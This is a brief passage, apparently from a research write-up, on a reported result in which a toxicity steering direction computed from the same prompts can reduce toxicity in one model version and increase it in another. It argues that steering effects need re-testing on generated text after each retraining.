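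If the reversal in the IF-GUIDE result is real, a direction computed in the same way from the same prompts can reduce toxicity in one version of a model and increase it in another. Anyone who steers a model and later retrains it would then need to test again, on generated text after each round of training, whether steering with the direction reduces or increases toxicity, because the prompt labels don't show whether the effect has reversed.
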